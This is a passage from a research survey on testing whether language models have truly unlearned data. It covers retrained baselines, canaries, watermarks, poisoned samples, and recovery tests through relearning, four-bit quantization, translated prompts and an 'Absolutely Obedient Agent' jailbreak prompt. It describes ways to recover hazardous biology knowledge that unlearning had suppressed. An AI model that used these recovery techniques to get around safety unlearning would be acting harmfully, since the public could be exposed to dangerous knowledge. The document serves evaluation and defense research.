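A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training. The base model is in effect the last checkpoint before fine-tuning. For pretraining data, a developer could look for a checkpoint from just before the forget set appeared. Unlike a retrained model, that checkpoint was not trained on the data that came after the forget set, so it needs a correction too.

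The best evidence on this comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, a set of open models for studying memorization. They pretrained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and inserted the same extra texts during different parts of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout.

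An earlier checkpoint is most useful as a reference when the data to be unlearned appeared late in training. If a text appeared only in the last quarter, the checkpoint at the 75% mark has had most of its training but none on that text. If a text appeared only near the start, the checkpoint before it is barely trained and makes a poor reference, though the finished model may retain little of the text. Text with copies scattered throughout the training data is the hardest case, because only a checkpoint from near the start is free of it. Developers usually shuffle their data, so any widely copied text is likely to be scattered this way. An auditor also needs a record of the order of the training data, which few developers publish.

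Retraining a smaller model on a sample of the retain set avoids the problem of timing. The method assumes that a small model's score predicts a large one's, or at least that the score changes predictably with size. That assumption is risky. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models with eight billion parameters memorized texts after fewer repetitions than models with one billion, but models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same texts less than models trained on 100 billion. A substitute with fewer parameters and less training data therefore differs from the large model in two ways that have opposite effects on memorization.

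When a small retrained model serves as the baseline, its weaker reasoning may matter more than its memory. Suppose a large retrained model could answer 40% of questions about a deleted subject by reasoning from related material, and a small one only 28%. An auditor who used 28% as the baseline would wrongly conclude that a correctly unlearned large model had retained knowledge. She could retrain models of several sizes and extrapolate from their scores, but she would have to assume that the trend continues beyond the largest model she retrained.

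### Models pretrained with material left out

Some researchers have already pretrained models with and without particular material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and filtered out text related to biological threats for others, using a list of terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's 24,453 biology documents. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

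The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored at the level of random guessing on WMDP questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the others, so 25% seems to be a reasonable baseline for this format. That baseline is too low for the full multiple-choice test in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

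The filtered models also let a reader see that another type of safeguard, circuit breaking, went too far on one test and not far enough on another. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues count this as better protection, but compared with a model that never read the material, it looks like over-unlearning. When the models judged each answer separately, those with circuit breaking scored slightly higher than the filtered models, which suggests that some knowledge remained.

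The models also differed when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models could use the passage, as one would expect if they only lacked the knowledge, but models with circuit breaking often still failed.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. They therefore also provide a reference for how slowly a model learns this material when it has never seen it.

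A filtered model is a close substitute for the retrained model only when the original model is its unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues offer their models so that researchers can apply an unlearning method to an unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one. An auditor examining a commercial model can't directly reuse the filtered model's scores, because the commercial model has a different size, corpus and training procedure. O'Brien and colleagues' filter is also crude. They deliberately set it to remove too much, so the filtered models lack some harmless biology, and it could still miss a relevant document that uses unusual terms.

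### Models pretrained with material added

Wei and colleagues took the opposite approach and added material to the training data. Their eight main models have one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained a standard model on ordinary web text and a perturbed model on the same text plus book passages, biographies, test questions and other insertions. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The project took about 200,000 GPU-hours.

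They decided at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts inserted zero times are therefore a properly matched comparison group. For the largest perturbed model, an attack based on the loss had these AUCs:

| Times inserted | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
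| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlearning texts that appeared only once would have almost no detectable effect, so Wei and colleagues used texts inserted 256 times. They tried three methods, including RMU, to make the model forget half of these texts and retain the other half. The resulting model was meant to match the standard model on the forgotten half and the perturbed model on everything else.

None of the methods reached the target. All brought the forgotten texts closer to the standard model's level, but they also damaged the model's knowledge of texts it should have kept. Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods erase knowledge of a whole type of text instead of just the selected examples. A test with unrelated retain-set questions could easily miss this.

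This target only approximates a retrained model, which would have trained on the texts to be kept but not on those to be unlearned. Combining the scores of two models assumes that removing one group of texts does not affect the scores on the other. Wei and colleagues found some evidence for this assumption when they trained three more models, each with only one category of insertion, and got results that closely matched those of the model with all the categories. The repetition is a larger limitation, because methods that fail on texts a model saw 256 times might still work on a patient's record that it saw once.

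### Why ordinary membership tests can't bound their errors

In *Hubble*, random choice provides the comparison group. Without random choice, an auditor may be unable to calculate how often her test would wrongly find a trace of the data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about people who want to prove in court that a developer used their work.

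To make such a claim, a newspaper must show that its test has a low false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test flags a model that never trained on the article. Estimating this rate directly requires training many models without the article, which the newspaper can't do. Testing the one available model on other unseen articles measures a different probability. Suppose half of all models trained without this article happen to assign it a very low loss, while other unseen articles always get a high loss. A test that flags low loss would raise no false alarms on the other articles, but it would wrongly flag half of the models trained without this one.

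Zhang and colleagues consider two attempts to find a better comparison. One compares articles published just before the model's training cutoff with articles published just after it, which reduces differences in topic and style. But this covers only articles from a short period. The developer may also have last collected that newspaper's articles months before the official cutoff, in which case the model was not trained on any of the articles being compared.

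The other substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach by imagining that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained without the novels would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter", because publication spread the name to reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites that remain in the training data.

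Auditors of unlearning face the same difficulty, even though they usually know that the original model trained on the text. An AUC target of 0.5 is justified for a group of texts if someone chose at random which ones to train on, but it can't bound the error for a text whose inclusion in training wasn't random.

### Canaries

A canary is an artificial text that someone plants in training data to see whether a model memorizes it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, possibly hidden in the page's code. To test a model, the publisher measures the model's loss on the real number and on other numbers the publisher could have chosen, then ranks the losses from lowest to highest.

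If the model never trained on the number, nothing connects the model to the publisher's random choice. The real number is then equally likely to have any rank. With $|X|$ candidates, the probability that it ranks among the first $k$ is at most

$$\frac{k}{|X|}.$$

For any fixed model, at most $k$ candidates can rank in the first $k$ places, and the publisher was equally likely to choose each candidate. If there are 1,000 candidates and the real number ranks among the first ten, the false-positive rate is therefore at most 1%. The test requires no retraining and no knowledge of what else was in the training data.

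Researchers often express the rank as exposure, a measure that goes back to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2019:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |X| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

With 1,024 candidates, exposure is 10 for rank 1, 5 for rank 32 and 0 for the last rank. A canary that the model never saw has an average exposure of about 1.44 and a one in 32 chance of an exposure of 5 or more.

This makes canaries useful for testing unlearning, because every rank should again be equally likely after exact unlearning. Suppose a canary has an exposure of 10 in the original model and 7 in the unlearned one. In a model trained without the canary, the chance of an exposure of at least 7 is one in 128, so this result is good evidence that some influence remains.

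With several canaries, a tester can also detect over-unlearning. If a publisher planted 20 independent numbers and unlearning was exact, their ranks should be spread evenly. If all 20 are in the bottom tenth, the model has learned to avoid them, because the probability of this by chance is $10^{-20}$.

The calculation limits how often the test wrongly finds a trace, but not how often it misses one. The test works only if the canary ranks near the top in the original model, and a canary planted only once in a large corpus may not rank that high. Repeating the canary makes the test more sensitive but also makes the canary less like an ordinary record. The canary must also contain no useful information, so that nobody copies it elsewhere, and it must survive the developer's data cleaning.

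### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the random signal through the wording of a whole text. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a program favors green ones when it writes or rewrites a text. In their example, an ordinary passage would contain about nine green tokens, and the watermarked one has 28. The probability of this happening by chance is around $7 \times 10^{-14}$. A model trained on such text tends to produce unusually many green tokens.

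*WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu et al., 2025) uses watermarks to test unlearning. Each data owner watermarks their text with a private key before giving it to the developer. After asking for deletion, the owner prompts the model and measures how strongly its answers carry the watermark. A model that never saw the owner's text should score about zero on average, so the owner needs neither a retrained model nor token probabilities.

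Lu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers. Each of 20 subject areas represented one owner, and one owner asked for deletion. In a retrained model, a good metric should give higher scores to retained texts than to deleted ones. The AUC measures how often it does:

| What else was in the retain set | ROUGE-L | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|
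| Exact copies of the deleted texts | 0.334 | 0.957 |
| Paraphrases of them | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| Neither | 0.974 | 0.965 |

WaterDrum has a clear advantage over ROUGE-L when the data contains exact copies. If another owner contributes the same abstract under a different watermark key, the retrained model is still trained on the content but shouldn't reproduce the deleted owner's watermark. ROUGE-L can't distinguish the two copies.

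Lu and colleagues also retrained models on the retain set plus varying shares of the forget set. WaterDrum's score rose almost exactly in proportion to the share, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.963, where 1 is a perfect fit. The $R^2$ for ROUGE-L was only 0.65 when there were no copies. This is partly because the fitted line had to pass through zero, while a retrained model's ROUGE score is well above zero. ROUGE-L would have done better with a known baseline.

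A score near zero is weaker evidence of forgetting when the model has gone through an unlearning method. The watermark is in the choice of words, so a model could lose it by learning to state the same facts in other words. Lu and colleagues' partly retrained models can't rule this out, because none of them had learned to suppress knowledge. Damage to the model can also remove a watermark. Two of the four unlearning methods Lu and colleagues tried removed the deleted owner's signal very well but also weakened the signals of owners whose data the model should have kept. The other two preserved more of those signals but left much of the one they were meant to remove.

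The choice of watermark also matters. When Lu and colleagues replaced theirs with an adapted version of Synth-ID, another watermarking method, the AUC fell to 0.549. No watermark can help with text a model has already learned without one. Lu and colleagues reply that owners can still watermark unreleased work, and that those with legal rights over their data can require developers to use a watermarked version.

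### Poisoned samples

Planted data can also teach a model a behaviour that it is unlikely to learn by accident. In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, someone adds a small pattern to some training images and mislabels them. The model learns to give the wrong label whenever it sees the pattern. If the pattern still works after the developer has supposedly deleted those images, some of their influence remains.

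Lu and colleagues describe two earlier tests of this kind, both for image classifiers. Guo and colleagues (2023) hid invisible patterns in images and measured how much less often the patterns worked after unlearning. Sommer and colleagues (2022) had users alter their own data before submitting it, so they could later check whether the developer had deleted it.

The baseline again comes from chance. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and a user picks the wrong label at random. If the classifier was trained without the poisoned images, it should give that label to at most about one in ten test images with the pattern. At a rate of one in ten, the probability that it gives the label to at least ten of 30 such images is about one in 2,200.

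Other researchers use poison to study whether unlearning can repair a model after an attack. *Delta-Influence* (2024) lists work by Pawelczyk and colleagues among studies that extend unlearning to adversarial attacks. An auditor who plants the poison has an easier task than the victim of an attack, because she knows exactly which samples to remove. *MUBox* (2025) also assumes the developer has identified the poisoned data, and finds that results on image classifiers vary greatly with the type and amount of poison. When the number of mislabeled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, the PGU method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy.

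Lu and colleagues note that poison can make the model worse even before unlearning, especially when the forget set is large. A harmless canary doesn't have this problem. A hospital, for example, could add a meaningless number to a patient's record, but it couldn't responsibly add a false diagnosis.

### Testing only what someone planted

The main objection to all three kinds of planted data is that results on them may not hold for other data. A developer who recognises the canaries can remove them and leave the real records alone. Even an honest developer's unlearning method may not work equally well on canaries and real records.

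In Hayes and colleagues' experiments on PaLM 2, unlearning reduced the strongest attack's accuracy below 80% only for random strings, and only briefly. An auditor who had planted random strings and tested the model at that moment would have overestimated how well it had forgotten the private facts and false answers. Wei and colleagues found that a model can memorize one detail of a biography but not another, and that random identifiers behave differently from many other details. A model that has forgotten a patient's record number may still remember her diagnosis.

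Planting realistic texts reduces the problem, but a hospital can avoid artificial text by randomly leaving some genuine records out of fine-tuning. If it later deletes a random group of the records it did use, the deleted and unused records differ only by chance, so a retrained model should behave the same on both groups on average. The hospital has to set this up before training, and the result applies to the group, so it can't show whether the model has forgotten a particular patient.

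## Recovery tests: how fast does the knowledge come back?

Planted data has to go in before training, so it can't help an auditor who receives a finished model. But she can still change the model a little, or change how she questions it, and see whether the forgotten material reappears. Testers make three main kinds of change:

- Relearning: they train the unlearned model briefly on part of the forget set, on related text or on unrelated text.
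- Compression: they store each weight with fewer bits, as companies often do to run a model on cheaper hardware.
- Changed prompts: they reword or translate the questions, or put examples or role-play instructions in front of them.

The usual argument from such a test has two premises:

1. The change gives the model no knowledge of the forget set.
2. After the change, the model shows knowledge that it didn't show before.

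If knowledge comes back after a change to the unlearned model, a recovery test takes this as evidence that the model held the knowledge all along. This inference assumes that the change itself adds no knowledge, which is a weak premise. *BLADE* (2026), for example, fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set itself, and any model would learn something from that, including one that never saw the data.

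The proper control is the retrained model, given the same additional training. Suppose an unlearned model regains most of the deleted answers in 50 training steps. If the retrained model learns them in 55, the result is hardly evidence that the unlearned model retained them, but if it needs 2,000, the evidence is strong. *UNO*, the study of image generators, includes this control. After 50 updates, every model unlearned on celebrity faces had recovered more than the retrained one, but results differed sharply between datasets.

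*UNO* compares how much each model gains, which can mislead when the models start from different levels. Suppose a retrained model goes from 25% to 31% on multiple-choice questions, and an unlearned model that refuses most questions goes from 3% to 31%. The unlearned model gains 28 points and the retrained model only 6, yet both end at the same low accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also warns that gains are hard to interpret when starting accuracies differ, and relies on accuracy after training.

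### When the test teaches the model

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that many recovery tests may themselves add the knowledge to the model. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of the benchmark's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model answer ones it has never seen, and these patterns would also help an unlearned model.

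Prompts can carry information too. In one earlier test, researchers used a computer search to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues compare the information needed to specify that many answers with the capacity of the string:

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

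The string can therefore hold the answers. To see whether this could matter in practice, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then used seven questions to search for a string that worked on it. The ordinary Llama model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8% when they put this string before the questions.

The calculation shows only that the answers could fit in the string. A search that used seven questions was unlikely to encode more than a thousand other answers, and the string may instead have made the model better at choosing between options. In another of their tests, an optimised string gave 53.9% accuracy when they scored the answer's letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Either way, higher multiple-choice accuracy after such a search is poor evidence that forgotten knowledge has returned.

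A recovery test can also lead to the opposite error, because a model that still holds all the knowledge may show little recovery if the tester picks the wrong format for the training text. Feng and colleagues found that knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the training text had the same format as the text used for unlearning.

They propose two principles. "Minimal information injection" means that a test should add as little information as possible to the model, and "downstream task awareness" means that it should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including free-form questions. They also recommend that testers state a budget for the information a test may add, report leakage across question formats, and use memorization tests as an additional hurdle.

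One such test is the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest such prompt has 8 tokens and the text has 20, the ratio is 2.5. For WMDP biology, the median ratio was 2.50 before unlearning, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. Feng and colleagues treat memorization after unlearning as proof that the unlearning failed, but consider the result inconclusive if they find none. Any fluent model can complete a stock phrase from a short prompt, so even a high ratio should be compared with a baseline.

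These experiments show that recovery tests can mislead, but whether the knowledge was gone in any particular earlier study depends on what that study's treatment could have taught the model.

### Testing on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid much of this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that don't help in guessing one another. They unlearn all the facts, then train the model on one part, $T$, and test it on the rest, $V$. If unlearning only suppressed the facts as a group, training on $T$ may undo the suppression and bring back $V$ too.

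Let $Y$ be the answer to a question in $V$, and $\theta'$ the unlearned weights. Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information, $I(\theta';Y) = 0$, which means that a different answer would have left the weights the same, apart from chance. A model produced by training $\theta'$ on $T$ is built only from those two, so it can't contain more information about $Y$ than they do together. If $T$ contains no information about $Y$, then any knowledge of $Y$ in the trained model depends on what $\theta'$ still holds.

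They unlearned four collections from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: years of historical events, general exam questions, WMDP questions without near-duplicates, and random birthdays of invented people. The model already knew the first three from pretraining, and they taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. Each test used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

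For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. For birthdays, it was high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

The formula counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 61.6%, but a model that guesses at random scores 25% and so gets a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting those 25 points from both models' scores lowers the recovery rate from 88% to 81%, so most of the knowledge still came back.

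For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger ran a proper control by giving the same training to a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. If the original model's accuracy was 98%, the control's recovery rate would be about 32%. The two methods with recovery rates below 35% therefore left the model close to one that had never seen the birthdays, at least as far as this test can detect.

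No such control exists for the facts from pretraining, because no version of the model lacks them. The premise therefore depends on which facts are chosen. It is convincing for historical dates, because knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. It is less convincing for WMDP, where training on hundreds of questions could teach any model to pick the longest option. Models pretrained without the hazardous material, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, could serve as the missing control.

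Small flaws in the data can change the result. In an early version of the birthday experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and training on $T$ after unlearning did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and training on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

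*Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses a similar split, retraining on 10% or 30% of the forget set and testing on the remainder. This avoids directly teaching the model the answers it is tested on, but the remainder also has to be independent of the part used for retraining.

### Related text and unrelated text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models on text that was related to the forget set but didn't contain the answers. For TOFU, they chose one book by each forgotten author, trained the model on material that never mentioned that book, and checked whether the model could name it again. After light unlearning, the model named the book in more than 70% of tests. After heavier unlearning, the titles were harder to recover.

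Hu and colleagues also trained the base model, which had not been trained on data about the authors, on the same text. It named none of the books before or after this training. In a similar test on passages from a Harry Potter novel, the control model's overlap with the true text was 0.145 before training and 0.141 after. The training text therefore didn't supply the answers in either test.

There is no such control for hazardous biology. After training on general background material, one model's average score for free-form answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. In a multiple-choice version, training on background text raised accuracy from 24.7% to 47.8%, while training on gibberish left it at 25.1%. Extra training alone therefore doesn't restore the answers, but we can't tell from these results whether the background text revived old knowledge or taught something new.

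To study why facts return, Hu and colleagues made a model memorize lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They then made the model unlearn the lists and trained it on portions that ended at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in the lists, and in no test when it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them largely intact.

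The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) suggested that training on text closer in topic to the forget set restores more of the forgotten knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR's text collections differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When they trained on each collection for the same number of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler scored about as well as text about the characters. However, they measured recovery by overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise just because a model starts writing normal sentences again.

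Their TOFU experiment is more convincing. The model had to forget ten authors and was tested on their full names. Further training used either other questions about the same authors or questions about the names of different authors. Training on different authors' names brought back more of the forgotten names, even though it didn't mention the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on different authors' names still restored forgotten names, while training on the other questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing.

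Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain that gradient ascent mostly suppresses the repeated wording, such as "The full name of the author is", and has less effect on the name that follows. Training the model on the same wording with other names reverses this suppression.

This design largely avoids the objection that the test itself teaches the model the answers. The questions about other authors came from the retain set, so a retrained model would already have been trained on them without learning the forgotten names. The test also counted only exact full names, such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", which a model is unlikely to guess.

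When the forget-set questions were paraphrased before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps. But the paraphrases also made the unlearning text less similar to the text used for recovery, so a different recovery text might still have brought the names back.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained unlearned models on ordinary web pages. These are their results on WMDP biology for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 71.0% before unlearning:

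| Method | After unlearning | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| LLMU, a form of gradient ascent | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| RMU | 10.8% | 72.0% |

The experiment didn't include a model that had never learned the material. Such a model might rise from 3% to 25% just by answering again, and might pick up a few habits that help with multiple-choice questions. But brief training on general web pages is very unlikely to teach it enough biology to score 72%, so the unlearned model probably still had most of the knowledge.

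### Compression

Rounding weights adds no text to the model, so compression gives the cleanest evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the standard calculation for a group of weights $\mathbf{w}$ stored with $N$ bits each:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|\mathbf{w}|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

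If the largest weight is 200, the step $\Delta$ is 25 with four bits and about 1.6 with eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 103 to 97. With four bits, both values round to 100, so compression erases the change. With eight bits, they round to different values, so the change remains.

Unlearning methods usually make small changes to the weights to avoid damaging the model, so four-bit rounding can undo much of their work. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter collection in MUSE, where the scores below measure how closely a model's continuations match the novels:

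| Model | Full precision | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model is the right control, and compression hardly changed its score. The two models trained with the penalty scored almost the same as it did at full precision, but they reproduced most of the text after compression. Across methods designed to protect the retain set, Zhang and colleagues report that models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at four bits. Eight-bit compression made little difference.

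A model can pass this test without forgetting. Gradient ascent alone passed because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on questions about material it was meant to retain. Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes to selected parts of the model, so that the changes survive rounding. When they did this, NPO with the penalty kept its text score near 17 after compression. But at full precision the same model scored 37.8 on questions about the novels, against 28.9 for the retrained model, so it probably still held some of their content.

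### Changed prompts

Rewording a question usually adds no information, so it can't teach the model much. Doshi and Stickland tried translations, simpler vocabulary and five worked examples from other subjects. Their most striking result came from translating computer security questions into Farsi, which increased accuracy by 1,750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below random guessing.

The model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. When it did answer, it was right 51.4% of the time in English and 46.8% in Farsi. These figures imply that it answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi, so translating them made it answer more often but not more accurately. The better evidence that it retained the knowledge is its 46.8% accuracy in Farsi, which is well above chance and about the same as the original model's 46.6%. It would still help to know how a model without the knowledge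 would do on those questions.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a second model wrote prompts to draw out facts about two forgotten TOFU authors and rewrote the prompts that failed. Several unlearned models had a forget quality above 0.91, but the automatic judge found leaks in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, compared with 87.5% for the original model. Translated questions without these prompting tactics produced leaks in only 2.95% of responses.

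The high rates suggest that the models still held the facts, but a model that is guessing also benefits from repeated attempts and from prompts that give hints, and some prompts included answer options or a partial context containing the target information. The judge counted any score above 0.2 as a leak and agreed with human reviewers in only seven of ten cases. The retrained model's rate on the same prompts would provide the missing baseline, as it did for repeated sampling.

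Refusals may be easier to reverse with a prompt than other kinds of unlearning. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to act as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The prompt raised the ROUGE score of a Llama model trained to refuse questions about 30 famous people from 0.456 to 0.805, about the same as the original model's 0.794. It lowered the score of a model trained to forget the same people by gradient ascent from 0.274 to 0.157. But when Chen and colleagues instead altered the second model's internal activations, its score rose to 0.538, so the drop under the prompt isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

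### What return and non-return show

If knowledge returns after a treatment that couldn't have taught it, then it was neither removed nor irrecoverable. If the treatment might have taught it, its return shows only that someone with the same access can obtain the knowledge with the same effort. That still matters when the weights are public, since a person who wants the information may not care whether training revived it or supplied it. If a hosted service doesn't let customers train the model, recovery through training is weak evidence of what users will see.

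If the knowledge doesn't come back, that is weaker evidence, because there can be causes other than forgetting, such as damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned Llama models and found that some recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Two RMU variants, whose changes were more specific to the target, regained 27 and 30 percentage points. A tester therefore needs to check that the model can still learn and answer other things.

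A test may also fail to recover knowledge because it used the wrong kind of further training. Fan and colleagues found that a model's vulnerability to further training differs substantially depending on whether the training material covers the forgotten subject. Deeb and Roger add that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others. They also recovered knowledge after using RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training, once they searched more widely over training settings. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a version of NPO meant to prevent relearning, and accuracy on the forget set still rose to 58% after further training.

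Even strong resistance to relearning doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, and the resulting models resisted later training on it more than twice as well as models whose developers had only filtered the data. A model can therefore be harder to teach than one that saw little of the material, which is useful for safety but is different from never having learned it.

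## Testing the metrics on models whose training is known

Recovery tests, like most of the other tests, are easiest to interpret when the tester also has the retrained model. Researchers who can't retrain a large model can still check their metrics on small ones. They train some small models on the forget set and others without it, and see which metrics distinguish the two groups. They can then apply the best metrics to large models and hope they work equally well there. Dorna and colleagues built a test of this kind into OpenUnlearning, their software library for comparing unlearning methods.

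### How OpenUnlearning grades a metric

The test uses TOFU's largest forgetting task, in which a model has to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors, and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts about those 20 authors (the taught models) and 30 without them (the untaught models). They varied the training text so that a metric couldn't succeed just by recognising familiar wording:

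| Taught models | Untaught models |
|---|---|
| All of TOFU | The retain set only |
| The same, with the 20 authors' answers paraphrased | The retain set, plus the 20 authors' questions with wrong answers |
| The same, with biographies of the 20 authors instead of questions | The retain set, plus biographies of random celebrities |

Each version used two checkpoints and five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. This makes 30 models per group.

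The faithfulness of a metric is the AUC with which its scores separate the two groups. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a model needs before it can complete the rest. Its faithfulness is 0.92, so the taught model scores higher in about 828 of the 900 possible pairs.

Robustness concerns models that have gone through unlearning. Dorna and colleagues made roughly 400 of these with eight methods and then changed them in two ways: they compressed the weights to four bits, or trained the model on the whole forget set for one epoch. Let $m$ be a model's score before the change and $m'$ its score afterwards, with higher scores meaning more knowledge, and let $\Delta = m' - m$. The two ratios are

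$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retrained}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\, 1\right).$$

Compression adds no knowledge, so a score that rises after compression was probably too low before. If extraction strength rises from 0.10 to 0.20, $Q$ is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. Training on the forget set does add knowledge, so $R$ uses the retrained model as a control and compares how much each model's score rises. If the unlearned model gains 0.40 and the retrained model gains 0.20, $R$ is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5.

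Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility. For each metric, they found the cut-off score that best separated taught from untaught models, and excluded unlearned models that still scored on the taught side. They combined $Q$ and $R$ by harmonic mean, then combined the result with faithfulness in the same way. A metric that always gave the same score would be perfectly robust but useless, and the harmonic mean prevents it from ranking well.

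| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE against a paraphrased answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
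| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The truth ratio here is the probability of a right answer divided by the combined probability of a right and a wrong answer, so a higher value means more knowledge. It separates the groups best, but extraction strength ranks first overall because its results are much more robust to compression and relearning. Fan and colleagues note that an earlier framework, UWC, also uses extraction strength as its core metric. This is modest support for the ranking, since the UWC comparison covered only four metrics and was based on how stable they were.

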